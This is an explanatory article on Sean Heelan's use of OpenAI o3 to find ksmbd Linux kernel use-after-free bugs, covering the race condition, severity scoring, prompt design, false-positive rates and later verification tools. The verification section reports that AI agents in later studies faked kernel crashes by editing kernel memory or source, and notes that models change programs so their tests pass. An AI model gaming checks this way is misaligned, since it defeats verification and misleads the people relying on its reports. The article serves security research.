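# Sean Heelan's use of OpenAI o3 to find a Linux kernel vulnerability

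## The Linux file server and its two bugs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a blog post of 22 May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had found a previously unknown bug in the Linux kernel. Heelan gave the model only source code and a prompt. Heelan had already found a different bug by hand, and began by testing whether o3 could rediscover it. In both bugs, the same kernel component discards its record of a user too early.

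ksmbd is a server inside the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using SMB (Server Message Block), the protocol behind shared folders in Windows. Most other operating systems support SMB too. A client connects to the server, logs in, and then sends commands to do things like open a file, write bytes or log off. The server has a separate routine, called a handler, for each command. Logging in creates a session, the server's record of who the client is, which lasts from one command to the next. Since version 3.0 of the protocol, a second network connection can join an existing session, so a client with two network cards can move data over both. This feature is called session binding, and the bug that o3 found depends on it.

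Most Linux file servers run Samba, an ordinary program that does the same job as ksmbd but outside the kernel. ksmbd joined the kernel with version 5.15, in 2021. The kernel controls memory, hardware and every other program on the machine, so an attacker who takes it over is free of the limits it places on ordinary programs. ksmbd also has to process whatever a remote client sends it, so an attacker may be able to exploit a mistake in it from another computer. In September 2025 the security outlet Red Hot Cyber reported in *Critical Linux Vulnerability* (2025) that a researcher had combined two already known ksmbd bugs into an exploit that runs an attacker's code in the kernel, with no action by the machine's user.

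Both bugs in Heelan's post are listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws that identifies each entry by a year and a serial number. Heelan found the Kerberos bug, CVE-2025-37778, by hand, and o3 reported the logoff bug, CVE-2025-37899. The logoff bug was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainers did not know of it when it was discovered. The term does not indicate how dangerous a bug is. By the time Heelan's post appeared, the maintainers had had a patch for almost four weeks.

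### The Kerberos bug

Both bugs are use-after-frees, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Code in C, the kernel's main language, has to request memory and then release, or free, it afterwards. It keeps track of the memory with a pointer, a variable that holds an address. The pointer still holds that address after the memory is freed, and the kernel may reuse the memory for something else. Code that follows the old pointer then reads or overwrites unrelated data. Often the machine crashes, but the result can be worse if an attacker has influenced what now occupies the memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899*, the Linux distributor's page on the logoff bug, lists leaked data, corrupted data and the execution of unauthorized code among the possible consequences of this class of bug.

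In ksmbd, this memory holds the user object, a small structure with the account's name and credentials. Each session has a pointer to its user object, `sess->user` in the source code.

Kerberos is a login system, common in company networks, in which a central server vouches for users. When a client asks ksmbd for a session by way of Kerberos, a function named `krb5_authenticate` deals with the login. It first checks whether the session is already valid, as it would be if a logged-in client were authenticating again. If so, it frees the old user object:

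```c
if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
```

It then calls a second function, which should check the client's Kerberos data and replace the old user object with a new one. Until that happens, `sess->user` holds the address of freed memory. As Heelan reads it, the code relies on either the second function installing a new object or, if the login fails, nothing using `sess->user` again. But some paths through the second function return without setting the pointer, and the session setup handler, which called `krb5_authenticate`, can still use it afterwards.

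Spotting this requires seeing how the session could already be valid at that point, noticing the paths that leave the pointer stale, and knowing what other code reads it. Still, Heelan thought he could explain it all to a colleague in ten minutes, and the steps happen in a fixed order: free the object, fail to replace it, read it. Heelan's patch (2025), *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate*, dates from 7 April and reached a stable kernel on 25 April. The kernel project published the CVE entry on 1 May.

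### The logoff bug

At first sight the logoff handler avoids the same mistake. It waits for outstanding requests to finish and marks the session as expired. Then it frees the user object and, on the very next line, sets the pointer to NULL, the value that means "points to nothing":

```c
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

This is fine when read from top to bottom, but ksmbd handles many requests at once, each in its own thread (a strand of execution that runs alongside the others). Session binding lets two threads on two connections share one session. o3's report, which Heelan reproduced in the post, described roughly the following sequence.

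1. Two connections belong to the same session.
2. Thread A starts on a request from the second connection, such as a write to a file. It adds one to the session's reference count, a tally of current users that keeps the kernel from freeing an object while something still needs it. The user object has no reference count.
3. Thread B starts on a logoff request from the first connection. It waits for other requests on the first connection to finish, but not for requests on the second.
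4. Thread B frees the user object and, a moment later, sets `sess->user` to NULL.
5. Thread A, still in the middle of its request, follows `sess->user`, perhaps to check whether the user is a guest.

The outcome of the last step depends on timing. If thread A reads the address before thread B has cleared it, thread A uses freed memory, which is the use-after-free. If thread A reads it after that, it gets NULL, and the kernel fails when it tries to follow that pointer. An attacker could still use that failure to crash the server.

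*CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reprints the kernel developers' description, in which thread A instead handles the second connection's request to bind to the session that is logging off. The flaw is the same, and thread A could be running any of a fair number of ksmbd's handlers, since many of them read `sess->user` directly.

This is why the logoff bug calls for reasoning about concurrency, that is, about how threads running at the same time can interfere with one another. Each thread's code looks reasonable alone. The wait in step 3 even looks like the safeguard that ought to prevent the problem, until one remembers that a session can have more than one connection. The Kerberos bug in its basic form needs no second thread at all, and someone following a single request through the code can find it. (Session binding does also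 open up a concurrent version of the Kerberos bug, which Heelan's first patch left in place.)

ksmbd's developers had run into trouble with the lifetime of sessions before. The ksmbd maintainer Namjae Jeon patched an earlier use-after-free at session logoff in October 2024, in a change that the stable-kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, signing as greg k-h (2024), circulated for older kernels. Another of Jeon's patches, *ksmbd: fix session use-after-free in multichannel connection*, repaired a race between threads that Heelan had reported, again over a session that one thread could free while another was attaching a connection to it. So o3 found its bug in code that people had already looked at for much the same kind of error, Heelan among them.

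Heelan's patch (2025), *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff*, only deletes the four lines shown above. The handler still marks the session as expired, but it no longer frees the user object while another thread may be using it. Steve French, a kernel developer at Microsoft, committed the patch on 25 April 2025. OpenAI had released o3 in the middle of that month, so discovery, report and repair took little more than a week. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-37899*, the fix entered the main line of development with 6.15-rc5, a test version of Linux 6.15. The CVE entry followed on 20 May, two days before Heelan's post.

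Older kernels took longer to fix. Nazar Kalashnikov's patch carried the fix over to Linux 6.6, a long-term version that many systems still ran, only in November 2025. Ubuntu issued its first security notices on 17 July, and in December it still listed the Azure and Google Cloud kernels of its 24.04 release as vulnerable (*CVE-2025-37899*, 2025).

### How severe, and how remote

Heelan's title calls the logoff bug a remote zero-day, but several vulnerability databases list it as local, which is an important difference for anyone who runs a file server.

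The databases use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 based on the answers to a fixed set of questions. These include where the attacker has to be, how hard the attack is, what access it takes and what harm it can do. Red Hat lists three scores for the logoff bug, all for an attacker with low privileges. Red Hat's own is 4.7, for a difficult local attack that can at worst take the system down. NVD's is 7.8, for an easy local attack that also puts the confidentiality and integrity of data at high risk. The CVE catalogue's own site gives 8.8, based on the same answers as NVD's except that the attack comes over the network.

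OpenCVE (2025), a site that logs changes to CVE entries, recorded the bug's severity score as 5.5 in May 2025, 4.7 in June and 7.8 in November. The gap between 4.7 and 7.8 seems to reflect a disagreement over step 5 of the timeline. Red Hat's answers fit a crash that depends on lucky timing, while NVD's fit a use-after-free that an attacker has learned to control.

The "local" label is harder to defend, because logoff requests and the requests they collide with both reach ksmbd over the network. NVD's data, mirrored in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025), include the local rating but no argument for it. The kernel project did publish its reasoning for a closely related bug, another ksmbd use-after-free caused by a race between threads, which has the same 8.8 rating. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-37926* (2025), the project explains that ksmbd listens on a network port, that the whole attack consists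 of SMB messages, and that the attacker needs no local access. The attacker does need a valid SMB account, however limited, or a guest account on servers that accept guests.

Much the same should be true of the logoff bug, since someone must log in before they can log off. "Remote" is therefore a fair description, as long as readers don't take it to mean that any stranger on the internet could attack any Linux machine.

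The Kerberos bug, which Heelan found by hand, has the higher severity score. The kernel project rates it 9.8 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) because it involves no race and because an attacker needs no credentials if the server admits guests. The extra point is weak evidence that the bug is more severe, since it comes entirely from the privileges rating, and the project counted guest access as "no privileges" for this bug but as "low privileges" for the related race.

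In either case, the machine is vulnerable only if it is running ksmbd. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Key Exchange Heap-based Buffer Overflow* (2024) describes the same condition for an earlier bug. This may help explain why the distributors' ratings differ so much. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) lists them as high priority at Ubuntu, moderate at SUSE (which nevertheless lists all its products as unaffected), low at Red Hat and "unimportant" at Debian.

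The most alarming claim, that the bug leads to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context", is in o3's words. Heelan quoted o3's report without separately endorsing that claim, and his post contains no working exploit. The claim is plausible given what other researchers have done with use-after-frees in general and with ksmbd in particular, but that falls well short of a demonstration, and the attacker would also have to win a race.

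Some databases do list a public exploit. The label seems to come from tags in NVD's data, which mark Heelan's post and a discussion of it on the forum Hacker News as "Exploit". CVELogic's count of two public exploits rests on two such tags. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-37899* counts three exploits but classifies all of them as write-ups. It also relays an October 2025 listing by the security firm VulnCheck that includes the bug among those attackers have used. Exploit Intel describes no attack, and the same page gives the bug a score of 0.06% on EPSS, a statistical forecast of exploitation. This is weak evidence that the logoff bug has a working exploit or has been used in an attack.

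## How Heelan ran the experiment and what o3 reported

When OpenAI released o3, Heelan was auditing ksmbd by hand, as a break from building tools around large language models. The audit had already found several bugs, and Heelan decided to use them as a quick test of the new model. The post describes the test on one of them, the Kerberos bug. It was suitable because a remote client can reach the faulty code, and because finding the bug takes several steps of reasoning but little knowledge of the rest of the kernel. By Heelan's count, the ksmbd functions between the arrival of a packet and the bug total about 3,300 lines of code.

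Heelan wrote the Kerberos patch shortly before o3 came out, so the models in the test could hardly have learned the answer in training.

### Choosing the code

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform as the core of an automated bug-finding system. Such a system has to select the code it sends to the model without human help. Ideally it would send the whole program, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its answers tend to get worse as the input grows. A person could pick out the few functions that matter only by knowing roughly where the bug was, so testing o3 on those functions would reveal little about how the system would perform without that knowledge.

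So Heelan looked for a rule that a program could follow, and built it around ksmbd's command handlers. The rule takes one handler and every function it calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of three. Heelan also included the functions that handle every request, which read data from the network, parse the request, choose a handler and close the connection afterwards. Without these, the model would have had to guess how the handler's data had been set up, which Heelan expected to cause more false positives (reports of bugs that don't exist).

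For the session setup handler, where the Kerberos bug is, this came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes).

The rule is only partly automatic. Heelan stopped at depth three because that was deep enough to include all the code needed to understand the Kerberos bug. A tool looking for an unknown bug would have no such guide. It could stop too early and leave out a function the bug depends on, or go too deep and give the model too much irrelevant code. Heelan also submitted only the handler he knew contained the bug, while a real tool would have to check every handler and would collect false positives from each. The first experiment therefore measures how often o3 finds a bug when it is given the code that contains it. *slice*, the developer noperator's introduction to a later tool of that name, puts the choice of code first among the problems that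 Heelan's post left for future work.

### The prompt

Heelan used a command-line tool called llm to send the queries through o3's ordinary API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. Each query combined five text files: a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), the code, an overview of ksmbd, a short note on session setup and a request to audit the code. In the repository Heelan published with the post, the code file is 98 kilobytes and the other four total about 4, so nearly all of each query was source code.

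o3 had no tools and was not part of an agent, a system in which a model works in a loop and can act on what it learns. It could not compile the code, run it, look up a missing function or test its own conclusion. It received the text and returned one answer.

In his system prompt, *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told the model to act as an expert on Linux kernel vulnerabilities and look for dangling pointers, which point to memory that the program has already freed. Most of the rest of the prompt is about avoiding false positives. The model had to write out the path from where a request enters the code to where the bug occurs, work out how an attacker could satisfy every condition along that path, and check the whole argument for contradictions and assumptions. Heelan also told it not to report hypothetical bugs, and said that no report was better than a false one.

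The instructions required the model to ask for the definition of any critical function missing from the input. But Heelan's script submitted each query once and saved the result, so nobody would have answered.

Heelan's overview of ksmbd, in *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, sets out a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they control. Attackers can connect to ksmbd over the network but do not control its helper program, which runs outside the kernel and which o3 was to treat as trusted. This rules out reports that depend on the helper turning malicious by itself.

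The overview also mentions that ksmbd starts new threads to handle connections and that "concurrent processing is possible". This hints at the kind of mistake behind the logoff bug, but the overview does not mention session binding or point to any particular function. The published overview is written for the session setup code. Heelan presumably adapted it for the second, larger experiment, but his post does not include that wording.

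Heelan had not run enough tests to tell whether the prompt helped or hurt, and he called it "equivalent to me saying a prayer, rather than anything resembling science or engineering". Simon Willison, who wrote the llm tool, quoted the line in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025) as a perfect description of what working on prompts feels like.

### The first 100 runs

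A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Heelan therefore submitted the query 100 times, with each submission and its answer counting as one run. Replying to a comment under the post, Heelan compared the method to fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and keeps the few that break it.

o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. In 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, which makes those runs false negatives. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false positives. The table sets these figures beside the other results in the post.

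| Model | Code supplied | Runs | Found the Kerberos bug | "No bug" | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 | 66 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 | Not given | Not given |
| o3 | All handlers, about 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 | Not given | Not given |

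The three figures in the first row add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain why. He counts the first two in runs and the third in reports, so perhaps two of the runs each contained two reports. He may also have made a mistake, in which case the number of false positives is probably 26. Outsiders can't check, because the repository contains only one sample report from o3 and one from Sonnet 3.7. The difference is too small to matter much.

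The comparison with Anthropic's Claude models is less reliable. Heelan describes o3's 8 successes against Sonnet 3.7's 3 as a two- to threefold improvement, but if the two models were equally good at this task, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5 never found the bug, and a gap as large as the one between it and o3 would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred if those two were equally good. The post also doesn't report how many false positives either Claude model produced, and a model that found the bug more often could still be less useful if it raised more false alarms.

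Sonnet 3.7 may also have been at a disadvantage. It has an optional mode in which it reasons at length before answering, as o3 always does. KTibow, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, suspected that Heelan had left this mode off. The command printed in the post doesn't include a setting for it, but it doesn't name a model either, so it doesn't show whether Heelan used the mode with Sonnet 3.7.

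KTibow's suspicion came from the style of the reports. Heelan published a sample from each model. The o3 report (*o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*) looks like something a human researcher would send to a maintainer, with numbered headings for the entry point, the conditions, the path through the code, the result and a suggested fix. The Sonnet report (*claude_3_7_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*) is about twice as long and reads more like a work log, reprinting one function after another and commenting on what to check next. Heelan generally found o3's reports easier to follow, though they were sometimes so brief that they became unclear.

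According to the o3 sample, `krb5_authenticate` creates the new user object, but a function it calls actually does so. The diagnosis is still correct, but anyone checking it against the source code would start in the wrong place.

### The second 100 runs

Heelan next tried a harder version, giving o3 all of ksmbd's command handlers at once. The handlers are in one file of about 9,000 lines, and adding the connection code brought the input to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, nearly four times as much as before. If this worked, a bug-finding tool could give o3 entire files instead of assembling a separate input for each handler.

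o3 found the Kerberos bug in only 1 of these 100 runs. The bug had not changed, so the likeliest reason for the drop is the amount of other code around it.

While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug, the logoff bug, that he had not known about. Willison takes the post to mean that o3 reported it in one run out of 100, which fits Heelan's wording.

o3 could not have found the zero-day in the first experiment, because the input did not include the logoff handler. It found the zero-day with the larger input, where it did worse at finding the known Kerberos bug. If Heelan had judged the larger input only by its score on the Kerberos bug, he would have had good reason to abandon it.

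### What the report revealed about the Kerberos patch

The logoff report also revealed a mistake by Heelan. His first patch for the Kerberos bug entered ksmbd's code on 15 April. It kept the line that frees the user object and added a line immediately after it that sets the pointer to NULL. This handles the case where the same thread later uses the old pointer.

But the logoff handler already set its pointer to NULL, and o3's report showed that a thread on another connection could still use the old address before that happened. Nothing in the Kerberos login code prevented the same problem. Heelan had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, possibly the multichannel race that Jeon patched, but had not thought of it when fixing the Kerberos bug.

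Heelan then went back to o3's reports from the first experiment. In some, o3 proposed the same inadequate fix. In others, it recognized that clearing the pointer was not enough because of session binding. In the o3 sample in the repository, which is from the first group, the model suggests setting the pointer to NULL or, "even better", waiting to free the old object until the new one exists. The second suggestion would not fix the bug either, since another thread could still be using the old object when it was freed.

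Heelan wrote that, in theory, he would have produced a better fix if he had used o3 from the start. He said "in theory" because there were so many false positives that he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the better solution. He noticed it only on a second reading, when he already knew what to look for.

The second patch, which Greg Kroah-Hartman circulated for Linux 6.14, removes the early free. When a client that is already logged in authenticates again, ksmbd now builds a new user object, compares it with the existing one and refuses the login if they belong to different users. Whether or not the users match, it frees the new object and keeps the old one, which other threads may be using. Freeing the new object is safe because no other thread has a reference to it.

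The remaining race has its own catalogue entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), dated 20 May, the same day as the entry for the logoff bug. Both fixes reached the main kernel together in Torvalds's *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*. So one report from o3 led to two repairs, although it described only one of the bugs and Heelan connected it to the other.

### Limits of the design

Heelan presented the work as a blog post about a quick benchmark, and it has the gaps one would expect. Before publishing, he had removed the code file used in the first experiment and had to regenerate it. He believed the new file was effectively identical but did not repeat the runs. Others can use it to run something very close to the first experiment, but for the second they would have to rebuild the 12,000-line input, because the repository does not include it.

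The prompt's effect is also unknown, because Heelan never reported results for a version without the warnings about false positives. The 28 false positives could mean that the warnings failed, or that there would have been many more without them. The instruction to look for use-after-frees also narrowed the search considerably. Both bugs are of that type, and both involve the same pointer. The experiment offers no evidence on how o3 would have done if asked to find any security problem.

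All the published numbers come from one program, ksmbd, and the success rates come from one known bug in it, the Kerberos bug. Heelan had other known bugs available and promised a later post on how o3 performed across all of them. He also promised to share the results of testing the prompt. Neither had appeared on his blog by late August 2026. The only other post there from 2025 or 2026, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, is about a different experiment on a different program. Without the promised results, the Kerberos bug might be typical of what o3 could find in ksmbd, or unusually easy or hard for it. Heelan also tested a narrow range of models. He told a commenter that he had not yet tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and planned to include it and newer Claude models in further experiments.

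Finally, Heelan, who read the output himself, knew this code extremely well. He had found bugs in ksmbd's session handling by hand, had exploited session binding before, and could recognize a correct account of a race between threads. Retr0id, another commenter in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, pointed out that this made him unusually well placed to pick out the real bug from the false reports, and thought automating that step would bring the larger gains.

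## Sorting true reports from false ones

In the first experiment, o3 produced 8 true reports and 28 false ones, so a reader would have to check an average of 4.5 reports to find each true one. That is a light workload, but it would grow for a tool that had to check every handler. If there were ten handlers, only one had a bug, and o3 produced false reports at the same rate for each, the reader would face 280 false reports and the same 8 true ones, or 36 reports for each true one.

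Precision is the share of reports that are true. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rate bug-finding systems because people can check the reports a system delivers but cannot count the bugs it missed. The paper also treats precision as a rough measure of how much human review the results still need. On its scale, a system is below the bar if most of its results are wrong, so o3's precision of 22% would put it there.

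### What 1:50 means

Heelan gives no tally for the second experiment, which used the larger input. He mentions only a signal-to-noise ratio of "~1:50 in this case", which readers have interpreted in different ways.

In its usual sense, the phrase means one true report for every 50 false ones, so a reader would have to check 51 reports to find the true one. Heelan thought he would need ten minutes to explain the Kerberos bug to a colleague. If each report took that long to check, finding the true one would take eight and a half hours, compared with 45 minutes in the first experiment.

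In the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter andix instead praised 1:50 as a "detection ratio", which suggests one find in every 50 runs. The known counts happen to fit this too, since o3 reported the Kerberos bug once in the 100 runs and the logoff bug apparently once. Other readers quote one in 100, the figure Willison gives for the logoff bug alone.

Heelan's wording suggests 50 false reports for each true one, but the post doesn't give the numbers needed to confirm this. That ratio would imply about 50 false reports if Heelan counted only the logoff bug as a true report, and about 100 if he counted both bugs. Either total is plausible, since o3 had produced 28 false reports from about a quarter as much code.

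The number of finds per run determines how many runs to pay for, while the number of false reports per true one determines how much someone has to read. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) confuses Heelan's experiments when it gives 8 successes in 100 runs as o3's result on the zero-day. In those 8 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug, which Heelan already knew about.

### How many runs are enough

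If a model finds a certain bug with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one run misses the bug, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* runs miss it. At o3's 8% success rate on the smaller input, 10 runs give a 57% chance of finding the bug at least once, and 28 runs give 90%. At the 1% rate on the larger input, 100 runs give 63%, and 230 runs give 90%.

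More runs also produce more reports to read. On the smaller input, 28 runs would yield about ten reports, two of them true. On the larger input, 230 runs would yield two or three true reports and around 115 false ones, at a rate of 50 false reports for each true one.

These success rates are uncertain. With 8 successes in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 15% (a 95% confidence interval), so a 90% chance of at least one success could take as few as 15 runs or as many as 65. A single success in 100 is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The uncertainty also weakens the comparison with Sonnet 3.7, because Heelan would have needed more than 300 runs of each model to reliably distinguish o3's 8% rate from Sonnet's 3%.

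The runs were fairly cheap, and either set probably cost less than paying an expert to read for a day. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $40 per million output tokens until 10 June 2025, when it cut both prices by 80%. At the earlier prices, the input for 100 runs cost about $27 in the first experiment and $100 in the second, before any discount for repeated input. Heelan does not report the amount of output, which includes o3's hidden reasoning. If it averaged 10,000 tokens a run, it would have added $40 to each experiment.

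The formula applies to one bug at a time. It does not predict how many different bugs repetition will uncover, because a model may find some bugs easily and others almost never. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, had an agent try to trigger 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, starting from the patch that fixed each one. It succeeded on 56 at the first attempt, and the total rose to 63 after a second attempt and 64 after a third. Further attempts at the remaining bugs added nothing. If every bug had the same 56% chance on each attempt, the total would have reached about 81 after two attempts and about 91 after three.

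Repeating a scan can also help separate true reports from false ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models' reports on JavaScript code with a reference list from the security company Snyk's own scanner. Of the listed vulnerabilities that a model found in at least one of five identical scans, 85% turned up in all five. Of the reports that matched nothing on the list, only 14% turned up in all five, and half appeared just once. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real bugs that Snyk's scanner missed. In Heelan's second experiment, however, keeping only the reports that recurred would have discarded the Kerberos report and, if Willison's count is right, the zero-day as well.

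### Checking reports by machine

Heelan's answer to false reports was a verifier, an automatic check that a reported bug is real. He told a skeptical commenter that with such a check it would not matter if a model produced "99% nonsense", because the check would filter it out. This is the reasoning behind his comparison with fuzzing.

Wu (2025), in *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem*, lists syzkaller, the best-known fuzzer for the Linux kernel, among the tools that have made fuzzing a standard way to find bugs. Very few of a fuzzer's inputs trigger a bug, but this hardly matters, because they take little compute to run and a crash shows which ones did.

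o3's reports lack that convenience. Each is an argument in English, and a wrong one can look as good as a right one until someone checks it against the code. To get the benefit Heelan described, somebody or something has to turn the argument into input for the server.

A Hacker News commenter, manmal, suggested that the model write tests to check its own leads. Another, threeseed, objected that models often change the program to make the tests pass. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher posting as moyix, replied that the model should have no way to change the program and should have to find an input that triggers the bug in unmodified ksmbd, as an attacker would.

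The kernel already has a tool that can detect a bug like this one when a test triggers it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* describes a detector for use-after-frees and out-of-bounds accesses. Developers compile it into a test kernel, where it checks memory accesses as they happen and reports the bad ones. Its most general mode slows the kernel considerably, so it is meant for debugging. Without KASAN, a read of freed memory could go unnoticed if the memory still held the old data.

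Later experiments confirmed threeseed's worry. In four cases, Pu and colleagues caught agents faking crashes by using a debugger to alter kernel memory or call kernel functions. In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code 100 AI-written bug reports to reproduce. Eight of the 24 crashes it caused came from modifying the kernel's source or interfering with the kernel from a privileged position. A verifier therefore has to check what caused a crash as well as whether one occurred.

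KASAN can report only errors that actually happen, which is a harder problem for the argument. One client should be able to trigger the Kerberos bug by sending the right messages in the right order. The logoff bug is a race between two threads, so a tester could send all the right requests and still trigger no error if the timing is wrong. A read that came slightly too late could still crash the kernel on the NULL pointer, which would at least confirm the race.

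Pu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using 100 real, exploitable vulnerabilities with KASAN running. Their stronger model setting reproduced 49 of the 76 bugs that did not involve a race between threads (64%), but only 7 of the 24 that did (29%). The weaker setting reproduced 55% and 21%, respectively. A filter that discarded every report it could not reproduce would have discarded most of the real races, even though the agents had the patches, which nobody has for a zero-day. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

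Wu and colleagues built a more specialized system, ReproCue, which learns from past reproductions how to set up each part of the kernel. It produced a matching crash for 49 of the 100 AI-written reports, while a fuzzer aimed at the suspect code did so for 9. It also reproduced 64 of 100 known bugs, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, its failures are poor evidence that a report is false. But a failed attempt cost only about 26 cents and took 83 minutes on average. At those rates, testing 51 reports to confirm one would cost about $13 and take about 70 hours of machine time, much of which could run in parallel.

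Without a verifier, whoever receives a report has to check whether it is true. In a passage that Willison quoted in 2026, Firefox's developers called this an "asymmetric cost", because prompting a model to find a problem takes little effort and answering a plausible but mistaken report takes a lot. They also said that better models and better filtering had changed the situation within a few months.

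Kernel maintainers seem more likely to confirm a bug when the report includes a working demonstration. They confirmed 34 of the 49 bugs (69%) for which Wu and colleagues sent one, compared with 9% of text-only reports from the same AI reviewer, Google's Sashiko. The gap overstates the effect of the demonstrations, because the 49 bugs had already passed a test that would have removed many false reports.

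A second model could instead judge the first model's reports without running any code. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report itself can sway the second model. The system it describes therefore tests a finding by running code wherever it can, and otherwise lists the conditions that remain unproven.

### Slice

Caleb Gross, a developer who publishes as noperator, built a tool called Slice in the summer of 2025 to rediscover the Kerberos bug more reliably. It reduced the number of false reports in Heelan's test case without running ksmbd. Heelan had given o3 one large block of code and asked it to find a bug, whereas Slice first uses conventional code analysis to collect suspicious places and then asks a model about each.

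Gross began with ksmbd's whole source directory, 58 files and 26,400 lines, and searched it with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that lets people query source code like a database. CodeQL's ready-made queries for use-after-frees did not find the bug. This did not surprise Gross, because people who write such queries usually try to avoid false alarms. So he wrote a much looser query and left the sorting to later steps.

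| Step | What it tests for | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL query | An object that one function frees and another uses | 1,722 |
| Call-depth limit | The two functions are at most three calls apart | 217 |
| GPT-5 mini | The use can really follow the free, and involves the same object | About 9 |
| GPT-5 | Someone could actually cause the bug, and under what conditions | 1 |

The only remaining candidate was the Kerberos bug. Gross repeated the process ten times, and Slice found the bug every time, at an average cost of $3.35. One run also returned a second report about a different part of ksmbd, but Gross had not reviewed that report when he published the results. At least 10 of the 11 reports were therefore true.

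That is far better than 8 finds in 100 runs, but several things changed at once. GPT-5 is newer than o3, and it received a few short extracts, while o3 had received 3,300 lines. Gross did not try GPT-5 on Heelan's original input, so his results do not show how much of the improvement came from the model. He also knew which bug he was looking for. He had chosen the program and the type of bug in advance, had taken the depth limit of three from Heelan's experiment, and could check whether the query's output included the bug he wanted.

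None of Gross's ten runs reported the logoff bug, although the kernel version he scanned, 6.15-rc3, still contained it. He had not set out to find it, but his method is probably why the runs missed it. Slice looks for a free and a use connected by a chain of function calls. In the logoff bug, the free and the use happen in separate threads, connected only by the session they share. The filter that removed so much noise may therefore also have removed the kind of bug that made Heelan's result notable.

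Gross said in an October 2025 talk that he still wanted to work on verifying Slice's results by running the code. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a similar series of filters that ends with such a test. On OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it flagged 28 of 15,232 functions as vulnerable. Further checks by a model, designed to challenge those findings, left 3, and the final test triggered 1 of them.

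### Whole files and single functions

o3's success rate on the Kerberos bug fell from 8% to 1% when Heelan gave it nearly four times as much code. The security company Semgrep found an even larger effect of input size on newer models in April 2026. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests on two vulnerabilities, in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, that Anthropic had presented as discoveries of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Semgrep gave five other models a simple prompt and either the whole file or only the faulty function, and ran each combination eight times.

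The three leading commercial models in the test (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) identified the real flaw as their main finding, at least in part, in 2 of 48 runs when given whole files and in 40 of 48 when given only the faulty function. All 8 failures with only the function were Gemini's, on the OpenBSD bug. In one run, the output of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 mentioned every element of that bug but then classified the code as safe.

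Semgrep recommends using conventional analysis to pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, much as Slice does. The company sells code-analysis tools, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the results do support giving models less code at a time. The results don't show how well the whole process would work, because Semgrep chose the function knowing where the bug was and didn't measure how many false reports the harmless functions would have produced.

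## What Heelan concluded and how other researchers read it

Heelan concluded in May 2025 that o3 would make expert bug hunters more productive without replacing them. He advised everyone in vulnerability research to work out which parts of their job o3 could help with, and thought this would be worthwhile even if models never improved further. Earlier models, from GPT-4 on, had shown promise but disappointed on real problems. He warned that o3 could still waste a user's time with nonsense, but said it was now right often enough to justify the effort.

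He also offered a rule of thumb that o3 has a "reasonable chance" of solving a problem, or helping someone solve it, if the problem fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. His own results make this look optimistic for a single query, since o3 missed the Kerberos bug in most runs even on the smaller input. The rule makes more sense for someone who can repeat the query many times and judge the answers.

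Heelan considered language models much closer to a human code auditor than to fuzzing or symbolic execution in their creativity, flexibility and generality. A symbolic execution tool runs a program with unknowns in place of actual input. It collects the conditions that the input must meet to follow each path through the code, then uses a mathematical solver to find an input that meets them. When this works, anyone can test the resulting input, but large programs have too many paths for the tool to explore. A language model can process a whole file along with a plain-English description of the program's purpose, but its answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

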